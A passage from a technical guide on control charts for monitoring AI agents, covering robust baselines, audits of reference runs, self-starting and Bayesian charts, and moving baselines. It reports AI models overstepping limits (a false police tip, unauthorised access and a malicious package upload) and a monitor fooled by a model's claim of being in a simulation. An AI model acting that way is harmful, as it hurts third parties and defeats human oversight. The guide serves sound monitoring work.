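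1. Pick a few days at random and calculate their averages and covariance matrix.
2. Calculate *T*² for all 60 days and keep the 31 with the smallest values.
3. Recalculate the averages and the matrix from those 31 days, and repeat step 2 until the group stops changing.
4. Start again from many other random picks, and keep the group with the smallest determinant.

The software then scales up the matrix to correct for using only the central days. As a last step, it usually adds back any excluded days that fall within the resulting limits and repeats the estimate.

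An older alternative to MCD, the minimum volume ellipsoid (MVE), uses the smallest ellipsoid that contains about half the days. Both methods can withstand nearly half the data being bad. Jensen, Birch and Woodall (2007) compared them in *High Breakdown Estimation Methods for Phase I Multivariate Control Charts*. MVE did better with small samples and few outliers, and MCD did better with larger samples or more outliers. MCD also gains more from extra data. With eight times as many days, its error shrinks by a factor of about 2.8, compared with 2 for MVE.

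Neither method can make up for too few days. Ten measures have 55 variances and covariances, and a search that relies on about half of a 60-day sample would estimate them from about 35 days. The company would do better to combine only two or three measures that ought to move together.

### Where robust estimates fail for agents

All these methods assume that most of the data are good and that the bad data look different from the good data, but neither assumption is safe to make about an agent's runs.

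If most runs are bad, a robust estimator describes the bad ones. Suppose the support agent should look up every order before issuing a refund but skips the lookup in 60% of refund runs. The median then describes refunds without a lookup. If the two kinds of run differ enough, screening will remove the 40% with a lookup, leaving a reference sample in which the agent never looks up an order. An ordinary mean would at least reflect both kinds of run.

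Other bad runs look normal on every convenient measure. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Filling in a web form is normal in such a run, so a count of actions would probably not have distinguished this run from harmless ones.

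Robust methods can also discard good runs. Suppose routine tasks take 4.5 tool calls on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and hard ones take 10.5, with a standard deviation of 2. If three-quarters of tasks are routine, as usual, the upper limit calculated from the median and MAD of individual runs is about 9.6 calls, which excludes two-thirds of the hard tasks. Since the checker flags hard tasks five times as often as routine ones, excluding those runs lowers the share of flagged runs in the reference sample from 2% to 1.4%. A chart based on the lower figure would give a false alarm about every 12 days instead of every 315. Screening each task type separately avoids the problem.

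Robust estimates computed from individual runs are useless for rare yes-or-no events. If the checker flags 2% of runs, the median and MAD are both zero, so every flagged run counts as an outlier. The median of the daily share of flagged runs does work. It would protect the baseline from a few days when the checker broke down, but not from violations that occur at a steady rate throughout the period.

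### Auditing the reference runs

The company can discover these problems only by having people read a sample of the reference runs and compare them with a written standard. The standard has to be specific and has to be written before the review starts. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive. But its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). An auditor who checked runs only against that list could have passed the false tip, unless they counted it as destructive. A standard for the support agent might require every factual statement to a customer to have a source in the trace.

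The number of runs to read follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three. If a share *p* of runs is bad and a reader recognises a bad run with probability *s*, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires a random sample of

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - sp)}$$

| Share of bad runs | Runs to read if the reader misses none | Runs to read if the reader misses one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
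| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

Reading 299 runs at five minutes each takes about 25 hours. That seems reasonable for a baseline the company may rely on for months, but looking for a problem that occurs in one run in a thousand would take one person more than six weeks. If the readers find three bad runs in 300, they have shown that a problem exists, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%, which is too wide a range for setting a limit.

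The sample has to be drawn at random from the whole reference period. Suppose the bad runs make up 1% of the total and all happened on one day out of 60. Reading 300 runs drawn from the entire period gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the 300 runs came from five randomly chosen days instead, the sample would cover the bad day only one time in twelve.

A company that suspects which kind of run contains violations can save time by reading more runs of that kind. If every violation occurs in a hard task, a 1% overall violation rate means that 4% of hard-task runs contain one, and reading 74 of those runs is enough. The suspicion may be wrong, so it is prudent to read some runs of every type. The company should also read the runs that robust screening flagged, but count them separately because they are not a random sample.

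Judge models can read far more runs than people can, but a judge may make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. In an assessment published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. In the most serious, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic later tested the records of these incidents with new monitors that read models' written reasoning. They caught the other three incidents but missed that one, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. A reader who looks at what the agent did before reading its explanations is less likely to make the same mistake.

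### Bad runs that come to light late

A reference sample can pass every check and later turn out to contain bad runs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended action by its models. Anthropic says the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact. It found the July police tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, Fortune reports. A 60-day reference period starting on 1 July would have included that run and ended a month before Anthropic found it.

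The security incidents took even longer to find. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. These were discovered in August, and one contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

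No sample size can make up for the missed transcripts, because an audit can find a bad run only if that run is on the list the auditors sample from. Before an audit, the support company should therefore compare its list of runs with an independent record, such as the provider's bills or the order system's access log.

The company should also keep the complete traces of the reference runs for as long as the baseline is in use, so that when it discovers a new kind of misbehaviour, it can search the old runs for it and recalculate. Suppose the company's standard did not cover invented delivery dates, and a search shows that the agent had been giving customers about one a day all along. The baseline for confirmed violations then rises from two a day to three. If the company started counting these cases in live monitoring but kept the old limits, the chart would give a false alarm about once a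 month instead of once every 220 days, and the agent would seem to have got worse.

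## Starting to monitor without a reference period

Stability tests, robust estimates and audits all need a reference sample, and some companies have to start monitoring before they have one. A new agent has no history. An agent that prepares supplier payments twice a week needs almost six months to complete 50 runs. If a company changes an agent's model or prompt every four weeks, each version produces only 28 daily values, which is too few for limits that are both reliable and narrow.

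A self-starting chart estimates the baseline and monitors the agent at the same time. It compares each new value with all the earlier ones, then adds the new value to the baseline.

### The self-starting CUSUM

Douglas Hawkins published the best-known version in 1987. It assumes that the values are independent and normally distributed, but that nobody knows their mean or standard deviation σ. The gap between the *n*th value and the mean of the earlier *n* − 1 values varies for two reasons. The new value has variance σ², and the mean of the earlier values has variance σ²/(*n* − 1). Together they give

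$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n-1}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{n-1}$$

The chart therefore divides the gap by the standard deviation of the earlier values, *s*, and multiplies the result by the square root of (*n* − 1)/*n*:

$$T_n = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\;\frac{X_n - \bar X_{n-1}}{s_{n-1}}, \qquad U_n = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(F_{n-2}(T_n)\right)$$

Because *s* is an estimate, *T* follows a t distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom, which has much longer tails than the normal distribution when *n* is small. The last step corrects for this. *F* gives the share of the t distribution below *T*, and Φ⁻¹ finds the value with the same share of the standard normal distribution below it. That value, *U*, goes into an ordinary CUSUM.

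Suppose a new support agent averages 6.1, 5.7, 6.5, 5.9, 6.3 and 7.4 tool calls per run on its first six days. Calculating a standard deviation requires two values, so scoring starts on day 3. The CUSUM detects rises and has an allowance of 0.5.

| Day | Value | Mean of earlier days | Standard deviation of earlier days | *T* | Score *U* | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | – | – | – | – | – |
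| 2 | 5.7 | 6.10 | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 6.5 | 5.90 | 0.28 | 1.73 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 6.10 | 0.40 | −0.43 | −0.38 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 6.05 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 6.10 | 0.32 | 3.75 | 2.33 | 1.91 |

On day 3, the value is 0.6 above the mean of the earlier values, or 2.12 standard deviations. Multiplying by √(2/3) gives 1.73. With one degree of freedom, 83.3% of the t distribution lies below 1.73, and the same share of the standard normal distribution lies below 0.97.

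The correction matters on day 6, when the value is 4.1 standard deviations above the mean of the first five days. Ordinary three-sigma limits calculated from those days would give an alarm. But five values are too few to estimate the spread well, and a stable agent's sixth value would be at least this far from their mean, in either direction, about one time in 50. The score is therefore only 2.33, and the CUSUM stays well below a threshold of 4.

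If the assumptions hold, the scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution exactly, from the third value on. The usual thresholds then apply without widening. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, false alarms come every 336 points on average, as they would if the company had known the true mean and spread. Lombard and Hawkins stress that this requires fresh starting values after every alarm. They also note that a fully satisfactory version exists only for normal data. For other distributions with several parameters, all but one must be known.

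### Q charts

Charles Quesenberry used the same scores in 1991 for his Q charts. A Q chart plots each score separately instead of accumulating them, with limits at about −3 and 3. It is the self-starting version of the Shewhart chart and, like that chart, is suited to detecting single abnormal days.

In the first few days, though, a Q chart detects almost nothing. The table gives its upper limit in tool calls for the example above. The last column shows the limit if the company already knew that the standard deviation was 0.5, perhaps from the agent's predecessor, and had to estimate only the mean.

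| Day | Upper limit, spread unknown | Upper limit, spread known |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |

On day 3, the agent could make 80 tool calls per run without triggering an alarm. Reusing the previous agent's estimate of the spread removes most of this problem, so a company that replaces its agent every few weeks should consider keeping that estimate and re-estimating only the mean. It should first check that the spread stayed about the same across earlier replacements.

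Quesenberry also worked out Q charts for counts and proportions, which can be applied to flagged runs. If the rate of flags has not changed, the flags should be spread at random over all the runs so far. Suppose the checker flags 30 of a new agent's first 1,500 runs and then 20 of the 500 runs on day 4. If the 50 flags were spread at random over the 2,000 runs, the chance of 20 or more falling on day 4 would be a little over 1%. If the company had known that the usual rate was 2%, the chance would have been 0.3%, and the same day would have triggered an alarm. With small counts, the conversion to a normal score is only approximate because counts are whole numbers.

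### Ranks instead of normal scores

The false alarm rate is exact only if the data are normally distributed, and an operator with six values cannot check this. Bourazas (2026) points out in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* that choosing the wrong distribution directly affects how the chart behaves when nothing has changed.

Sequential ranks avoid the assumption. The chart records only where the new value ranks among all the values so far, counting from the lowest. If nothing has changed, the *n*th value is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to *n*, whatever the distribution. Subtracting the average rank and dividing by the standard deviation gives a score for the CUSUM:

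$$\xi_n = \frac{r_n - \frac{n+1}{2}}{\sqrt{\frac{n^2-1}{12}}}$$

In the example, day 6 has the highest of six values, so its score is 2.5/1.71 = 1.46. The score would be the same even if the agent had made 740 tool calls per run. No score can exceed 1.73, so with an allowance of 0.5, a total that starts at zero takes at least four very high days to pass 4. A company that uses a rank chart therefore needs a separate rule for single extreme days, such as a fixed cap on tool calls.

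*Sequential rank CUSUMs for location and dispersion* develops such charts for changes in both the level and the spread. *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* (Jun Li, 2017) looks for any change in the distribution. Its chart divides the range of past values into intervals that values should fall into equally often, and estimates the new distribution from the data since the CUSUM was last at zero. After an alarm, it also indicates what kind of change occurred.

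If the company knows what the median should be, it can use more of the information in the data. *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (Lombard and van Zyl, 2017) ranks the distances from a known median and gives each rank a plus or minus sign. The method assumes the distribution is symmetric around that median, which would be unsafe for raw tool calls. But if a new agent and its predecessor handle random halves of the same day's complaints, the daily difference between their averages is symmetric around zero as long as they behave alike, so the method can be used on that difference.

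The signed-rank chart does not assume normal data, and it loses little sensitivity when the data are normal. In that case, a small shift that comes late enough affects it about as much as a shift 0.98 times as large would affect an ordinary CUSUM. With heavy-tailed data (a t distribution with three degrees of freedom), the ratio is 1.37, so using ranks helps. Lombard and van Zyl found that these approximations worked well for shifts after 50 observations, but when the shift was there from the start, detection took substantially longer than predicted.

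Rank charts can keep their intended false alarm rate without any starting values, but they need some before they can detect a change. The second value, for example, can only rank above or below the first, however large the difference. Bourazas recommends collecting at least 50 in-control values before using the rank-based charts in his lecture, and an operator who can do that is close to having a small reference sample.

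### How an early change disappears into the baseline

The main weakness of self-starting charts is that an undetected change becomes part of the baseline. If the agent's level shifts after *m* ordinary values, then after *j* more values the running mean has moved this share of the way to the new level:

$$\frac{j}{m+j}$$

If the shift comes after 10 values, the next 10 move the running mean halfway to the new level, compared with only 9% of the way if it comes after 100. The shifted values also inflate the running standard deviation, which lowers the scores further.

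This leaves little time for detection. With a known baseline, a shift of one standard deviation and the usual allowance of 0.5, the CUSUM would rise by 0.5 a day on average for as long as the shift lasted. On a self-starting chart with only 10 ordinary values before the shift, the average score falls below the allowance after about eight days. The CUSUM rises by roughly 1.5 over those days, and the alarm threshold is 4. With 100 ordinary values before the shift, the average score stays above the allowance for about 80 days, and the chart will almost certainly give an alarm.

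Bourazas likewise describes absorption as most severe early on, when the estimates are based on few values and each new value changes them most. Once the baseline has absorbed a shift, the next alarm is largely due to chance and does not indicate when the agent changed.

The chart can then flag the repair instead of the fault. Suppose the support agent stops checking orders on day 11 and nobody notices for 100 days. By then, most of the baseline data comes from after the fault began. When someone corrects the prompt, the return to normal will probably trigger an alarm within a couple of weeks, even though the original fault did not.

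Gradual drift is harder for the baseline to absorb, because the running mean gives old values as much weight as new ones. If an agent's growing memory adds 0.02 tool calls per run each day, the running mean is about 0.6 calls below the current level after 60 days. The CUSUM will therefore probably give an alarm eventually. If the agent is new, the alarm may just mean that it is still settling in. A baseline that used only a moving window of recent runs would follow the drift more closely.

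An operator should act on the first alarm from a self-starting chart, because the total can fall back below the threshold while the agent is still misbehaving. On an ordinary CUSUM, a real shift keeps pushing the total up until somebody deals with it. Bourazas advises stopping the process, investigating, and restarting the chart with the earlier in-control data if the operator makes a correction. This conflicts with Lombard and Hawkins's rule of collecting fresh starting values for each restart. Keeping the old data gives a more precise baseline and makes the chart less likely to absorb an early shift into it, but the false alarm rate is then no longer exact. For an agent with one value a day, those benefits seem to outweigh the loss of an exact rate.

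### How much the early values matter

Even if nothing changes, the first few values affect how often the chart gives false alarms. Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer (2015), in *The Conditional In-Control Performance of Self-Starting Control Charts*, simulated practitioners who used the same chart but drew different early values. Their average times between false alarms varied significantly, but surprisingly little compared with what practitioners get from a reference sample and fixed limits. A plausible reason is that a self-starting chart keeps correcting its early estimates, while the error in fixed limits stays the same.

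Lombard and Hawkins wrote their defence of these charts, described earlier, in reply to this study. They also compare the charts with an ordinary two-sample t-test. If one sample's mean is held fixed in every repetition, the t-test no longer has its stated error rate, yet nobody concludes that it is invalid. Their reply concerns chance differences between early samples, so it does not help an operator whose early values contain a real change.

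That problem has two remedies, and both require going back over the early data. According to Jones-Farmer and colleagues, Sullivan and Jones noticed how badly early shifts distort the estimates and suggested a thorough retrospective study once enough data had accumulated. After about 60 days, the support company could run the stability tests described earlier.

Hawkins and Edgard Maboudou-Tchao proposed also running the self-starting chart backwards, from the latest value to the first. Suppose the agent's level rose by one standard deviation after day 10, and the company now has 60 days of data. The forward chart had only 10 values from the old level to compare with the new ones. The backward chart starts with 50 values from the new level, which give a fairly precise baseline, and the 10 older values then appear as a fall. They add about 3.8 on average to a CUSUM for falls, compared with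 about 1.5 in the forward direction.

That is just under the threshold of 4, so the backward chart would miss many such shifts. A likelihood-ratio scan of the 60 days would also detect this shift less than half the time. Whichever method the company uses, ten days of data are often too few to show that the agent used to behave differently. Both checks take little effort, though, and a larger shift would be much easier to detect.

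### Starting from prior information

Companies usually know something about a new agent before its first run. A Bayesian chart expresses that knowledge as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with each new value. *Predictive Control Charts (PCC)*, by Bourazas, Kiagias and Tsiamyrtzis, uses the updated distribution to predict the next value. If the actual value falls outside the predicted range, the chart raises an alarm.

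The calculation is simple when the values are normal and the spread σ is known. Let the prior mean be μ₀, and let the prior carry as much weight as *n*₀ observations. The predicted mean is then a weighted average of the prior and the data so far:

$$\mu_{n-1} = \frac{n_0\,\mu_0 + (n-1)\,\bar X_{n-1}}{n_0 + n - 1}, \qquad \text{limits} = \mu_{n-1} \pm 3\sigma\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n_0 + n - 1}}$$

Without a prior, *n*₀ is zero and the chart is the same as a Q chart with known spread. A prior lets monitoring begin on the first day. If the support company expects an average of 6.0 tool calls, gives that estimate the weight of 20 days of data and assumes σ is 0.5, the first day's limits are about 4.5 and 7.5.

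A good prior also makes the baseline absorb a change more slowly. If the agent's level shifts after 10 ordinary days, the predicted mean moves only a quarter of the way to the new level over the next 10 days, compared with half without the prior.

The predictive chart, like a Shewhart chart, is designed to detect single unusual values. Bourazas recommends running a related CUSUM alongside it to detect lasting shifts. For each new value, the CUSUM calculates the likelihood under the current prediction and the likelihood if the mean had shifted by a chosen amount, then adds the logarithm of their ratio to a running total.

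The prior could come from tests or from the agent's predecessor, but the new agent may behave differently from either. Suppose the predecessor averaged 6.0 tool calls and the new agent averages 7.0 for a harmless reason: it checks each order more carefully. If the prior carries as much weight as 20 days of data, the upper limit on day 1 is 7.54, and an ordinary day has a 14% chance of exceeding it. The predicted mean moves slowly towards 7.0, reaching only about 6.5 by day 20. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first 20 days is about 70%, compared with 5% if the prior had been right.

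A prior that is too high causes as many false alarms at the lower limit and also makes increases harder to detect. If the company had expected 7.0 and the agent averaged 6.0, the upper limit would start five standard deviations above the agent's true level.

Giving the prior less weight limits the harm if it is wrong. If the prior counts as only one day of data, the wrong prior of 6.0 produces an alarm within 20 days only about 8% of the time. But a prior with so little weight hardly slows absorption. *Self-Starting Methods in Bayesian Statistical Process Control & Monitoring* (Bourazas, 2021) sets the weight with a "power prior", which multiplies the influence of each past observation by a number between 0 and 1. A typical choice makes all the historical data together count as one observation, but more relevant data can have more weight. For example, at a weight of 0.1, a predecessor's month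 of 15,000 runs with 300 flags would count as 1,500 runs with 30 flags.

Suppose instead that the correct level is 6.0, and the new agent averages 7.0 because a faulty tool makes it repeat its lookups. The numbers are the same, so the chart again has about a 70% chance of giving an alarm within 20 days, but this time the alarm is right. The company cannot tell a wrong prior from a faulty agent by looking at the chart, so somebody has to read the traces. If nobody does, 7.0 will count as normal on the chart within a few months in either case.

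### Whether these charts can replace a reference study

The strongest argument for starting early concerns estimation error. Lombard and Hawkins call the reference samples that fixed limits need "inordinately large and unproductive", and a company might have to wait 300 days to collect one. *Self-Starting Multivariate Control Charts For Location And Scale* (Maboudou-Tchao and Hawkins, 2011) reports that self-starting methods give exact control of false alarms from the start.

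Jones-Farmer and colleagues accept these charts only where data arrive slowly and there is too little history to estimate a baseline, as in low-volume manufacturing. Even there, they consider a thorough reference study just as necessary. A company that skips it may never learn where the variation comes from, whether the process is stable or which model fits it. Zwetsloot and colleagues add that the charts rest on strict assumptions that can be impossible to verify, and that the benefits of self-starting and Bayesian methods are not yet well understood.

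Hawkins's method works for a stable, normal process whose mean and spread are unknown. An AI agent may not be stable, especially in its first days, when operators are still correcting it and its memory is nearly empty. The first ten values are therefore the most likely to include a change, and absorption is also worst for those values. Some recent Bayesian work still uses a reference study. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) describes a chart that learns the in-control state from reference data and then estimates whether the process is currently acceptable.

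A self-starting chart therefore works best as a temporary monitor while the reference sample accumulates. The support company could start a Q chart and a self-starting CUSUM in the first week, use the old agent's spread, and log every change to the new agent. After a planned change of model or prompt, it should restart the mean so that the chart doesn't absorb the change. After about 60 days, it can test the whole period for stability, run the chart backwards and calculate proper limits.

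The company hardly needs a self-starting chart for measures taken on individual runs, because it has 15,000 runs after a month. Such a chart is better suited to the supplier-payments agent, or to an agent that the company replaces every four weeks. However, four weeks is too short for any chart with one value a day to detect small shifts reliably, so comparing each new version with the previous one on similar tasks is likely to reveal more than monitoring each version separately.

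Without a sound prior, none of these charts can detect an agent that is faulty from its first run. If the new agent skips the order lookup in 30% of refunds from day 1, a self-starting chart uses 30% as its normal rate. Running the chart backwards doesn't help, because the data contain no change in the rate, and the agent will pass a later stability test for the same reason. A prior based on the predecessor's data might expose the fault, but a prior based on tests would not if the new agent skipped the lookup there too.

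The company therefore needs a standard that does not depend on the agent's own history, such as a rule that every refund must follow an order lookup. It also needs people to read the early runs. This is easiest for agents that run rarely, which are also the agents for which self-starting charts are most useful. At five minutes each, reading all of the payments agent's first 50 runs takes about four hours, spread over six months.

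## Updating the baseline as the agent and its work change

A baseline describes the agent as it was during the reference period. Suppose the support company's baseline comes from 60 stable days, with an average of 6.0 tool calls per run and a standard deviation of 0.5 between days. Over the following months, customers bring new problems, the agent's memory fills up and somebody edits the prompt. The company has to decide which of the resulting changes in behaviour to accept as normal.

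### Fixed and moving baselines

The company can estimate the baseline once and keep it (a fixed baseline), or re-estimate it every day from, say, the previous 30 days (a moving baseline). With a fixed baseline, an agent that has changed for good reasons keeps triggering alarms. A moving baseline avoids those alarms by adapting to the agent's behaviour, but it also adapts when that behaviour is deteriorating.

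Suppose the support agent saves notes on products and return rules in its memory store, and nobody deletes the old ones. A few more notes go out of date every day, so the agent needs slightly more tool calls to recover from wrong information. If the average rises by 0.01 calls per run each day, or 0.02 standard deviations, then after 200 days the agent makes two extra calls per run, a change of 4 standard deviations.

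When a measure drifts by *d* a day, the mean of the previous *w* days trails the current level by

$$d\,\frac{w+1}{2}$$

For a 30-day window this is 0.02 × 15.5 = 0.31 standard deviations, and it stays at 0.31 no matter how far the agent has drifted. The table shows the effect on a chart with three-sigma limits, assuming the company knows the standard deviation exactly.

| Days of drift | Total change (standard deviations) | Chance of an alarm that day, fixed baseline | Chance of an alarm that day, moving baseline |
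|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 60 | 1.2 | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 4.0 | 84% | 0.4% |

On an ordinary day the chance of an alarm is 0.27%. The fixed chart has about an even chance of giving its first alarm by day 60, while the moving chart gives alarms at almost the same rate as if nothing were wrong. A CUSUM on the moving baseline does somewhat better, giving an alarm about every two months. But an operator who then looked for a recent change would not find one, because the last few weeks look much like the weeks before.

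AWS recommends moving baselines, with weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer windows for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". That is true of an agent that keeps changing, but AWS also says on the same page that a monitor should catch a slowly rising escalation rate, which a weekly window would hide. With the ageing memory store, for example, a seven-day mean trails the agent by only 0.08 standard deviations.

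Short windows also cause more false alarms. Three-sigma limits calculated from seven daily values produce a false alarm about once a month even if the agent never changes, compared with about once every 160 days for a 30-day window. Weekly windows therefore suit measures taken on individual runs, which supply 3,500 values a week, better than daily averages.

### A simulation of agents that learn

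Some agents are supposed to change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that answered 50 questions from memory. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed from time to time, while the other 40 answers stayed the same. An agent that did not receive a new answer directly could learn it only by asking another agent. At each step, the monitor condensed all the agents' answers into a single number describing the group's state and plotted it.

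With fixed limits calculated from steps 100 to 300, the number drifted below the lower limit and triggered repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. With limits calculated from the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within them.

Helm and colleagues also prove a lemma about what a moving window costs. Suppose the plotted value shifts by δ and stays there. Once every value in the window comes from after the shift, the window's mean has shifted by δ too, and the two cancel:

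$$\frac{(x_t+\delta)-(\bar x_{\text{window}}+\delta)}{s_{\text{window}}} = \frac{x_t-\bar x_{\text{window}}}{s_{\text{window}}}$$

Once a moving window contains only data from after a shift, the chance of an alarm returns to what it was before the shift. A chart with a 30-day window therefore has 30 days to detect a lasting change of any size. With three-sigma limits, it has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a shift of one standard deviation in that time. A CUSUM that takes its mean and spread from a moving window also absorbs the shift. Helm and colleagues also find that a moving baseline can miss deliberate misbehaviour that develops gradually.

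The simulated agents were simple ones that looked up stored answers, shared one small model and used a fixed prompt. A simpler program replaced the model in experiments that needed hundreds of repetitions. The monitor also calculated its numbers from all the steps, including later ones that a live monitor would not yet have. The theory assumes that ordinary values are independent and share one distribution, but Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this does not hold even in their simulation. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect all harmful drift. The warning about moving windows does not depend much on these simplifications, because the cancellation is simple arithmetic.

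In the same simulation, some agents never replaced an answer they already had. Their behaviour soon stopped changing, so a chart of it would have been flat, but their accuracy on the ten changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance. An agent that behaves exactly as before may therefore be giving wrong answers once the facts have changed. The support company should also chart whether its agent's answers are correct, for example by checking stated delivery dates against the order system.

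### Cautious learning

Updating a baseline can also help even if the agent never changes, because limits set from a small reference sample have to be wide and later data could narrow them. But the later data may contain a change that nobody has noticed. Self-starting charts are the most exposed to this risk because they update after every value.

Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*, delay each update until the new data support the view that the process is stable. Let *d* be the number of values since the last update, and let x̄ and *s* be the mean and standard deviation now in use. The chart updates them, using all the data so far, as soon as

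$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{x_j-\bar x}{s}\right)^2 < A\,d - B$$

with *A* = 1.5 and *B* = 50 as the suggested settings. If nothing has changed, each squared term averages about 1, so the left side grows by about 1 a day. The right side starts at −50 and grows by 1.5 a day, so it overtakes the left side after about 100 days. A lasting shift of δ standard deviations raises the average term to 1 + δ² and postpones the update. The table gives the expected delay, assuming that the first estimates are accurate, and the average wait for an alarm from three-sigma limits.

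| Lasting shift (standard deviations) | Expected time to the first update | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 days | 370 days |
| 0.25 | 114 days | 281 days |
| 0.5 | 200 days | 155 days |
| 0.75 | No update expected | 81 days |
| 1 | No update expected | 44 days |

The effects of the ageing memory store would not enter this baseline either. As the agent drifts away from the old mean, the squared terms grow at an increasing rate and the expected sum never falls below the line, so the chart keeps its old estimates and behaves like one with a fixed baseline.

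Capizzi and Masarotto report that the method makes in-control run lengths vary less from one operator to another and significantly improves detection, compared with widening the limits permanently. Their supplementary tables show how far the threshold can fall as reference values accumulate. For a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a target of 500 points between false alarms, the threshold is about 8.0 with 50 reference values and 5.5 with 500. It would be 5.1 if the company knew the mean and spread exactly.

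The suggested settings are not always cautious enough. In *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022) simulated Shewhart charts that started from 50 reference values. After a shift of half a standard deviation, more than 60% of the charts updated before they gave an alarm, so the shifted data became part of the baseline.

Adding shifted values to the reference data did not always make the charts worse. Huberts and colleagues compared limits from 50 good values with limits from 50 good values plus 115 values shifted by a quarter of a standard deviation. The larger sample let them reduce the multiplier from 3.61 to 3.26, and its limits were more accurate on average despite the bad data. With 500 or more reference values, estimation error is already small and updating often did harm, so they recommend considering no updates for samples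 of that size.

For smaller samples they propose settings that depend on the sample size *m* and on the smallest shift δ that matters to the operator. For shifts above one standard deviation, they use *A* = 2 and *B* = 50. For smaller shifts on a Shewhart chart, the settings are

$$A = \max\!\left(\left\lceil 2-\tfrac{1}{2}|\delta|-\tfrac{m-50}{250}\right\rceil,\,0\right), \qquad B = (m+50)\,|\delta|$$

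where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With the support company's 60 days and a δ of 0.5, this gives *A* = 2 and *B* = 55, and the first update would come after about 55 ordinary days instead of 100. Huberts and colleagues tried their settings on measurements from a truck factory, where a tool tightened engine bolts and the torque changed shortly after the 200th measurement. The chart with the original settings never updated and gave an alarm at measurement 255. The chart with the new settings had narrowed its limits by then and gave an alarm about 35 measurements earlier. One data set is weak evidence, and faster updating also gives an undetected fault more chance to enter the baseline.

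Both versions work poorly when the first estimate of the spread is too low. If *s* is 18% or more below the true value, each squared term is at least 1.5 on average even on ordinary days, and the original rule is not expected to update. A chart whose limits are far too narrow would therefore keep them, even though new data are most needed in that case.

The method in *Alternative parameter learning schemes for monitoring process stability* (Zago and Capizzi, 2023) makes updating less likely whenever the chart shows signs of a change, instead of waiting for one long test. In simulations, it detected small, early shifts better than updating after every value, and larger or later shifts about as well. The paper illustrates the method with the sudden rise in intensive-care patients in New York in 2020. *Implementation of self-starting monitoring schemes based on online parameter learning* (Capizzi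 and Zago, 2022) reports promising results for counts, which are closer to a chart of flagged runs. Another extension monitors the mean and the spread together. According to *Calibration of a joint monitoring scheme with cautious parameter learning* (Wendler, Beruvides and Tercero Gómez, 2025), the main difficulty is setting the two charts' limits so that the pair still meets its guarantee.

The main obstacle for an AI agent is time, because the original rule needs about 100 unchanged days before its first update, and many operators will have edited the prompt by then. Cautious learning also cannot distinguish a good change from a fault. If the agent starts checking orders more carefully and its average rises by one standard deviation, the rule will keep the old baseline until a person steps in.

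### Keeping a fixed reference beside a moving one

A company can use both a fixed and a moving baseline and let a person decide when the fixed one should change. The moving chart compares each day with recent weeks to catch sudden changes. Once a month, someone compares the moving mean with the fixed mean to see how much the agent's behaviour has changed since the fixed baseline was set.

This comparison is more sensitive than it may seem, because it uses averages. With 60 days in the fixed reference and 30 in the moving window, the standard error of the difference is

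$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{60}+\tfrac{1}{30}} \approx 0.22$$

standard deviations. By the second monthly review, the ageing memory store has pushed the moving mean about 0.89 standard deviations above the fixed one, or four standard errors. Somebody would then have a good reason to look at the memory, although the moving chart has probably been quiet throughout.

Comparison with the fixed reference also detects legitimate learning, as in Helm and colleagues' simulation, so someone has to find the cause of the change. The company repairs a fault and keeps the baseline, but resets the baseline after an improvement or a lasting change in the work. If only the mix of tasks has changed, adjusting for task type may make a reset unnecessary. If nobody can find the cause, the company should keep the old baseline while people read more runs.

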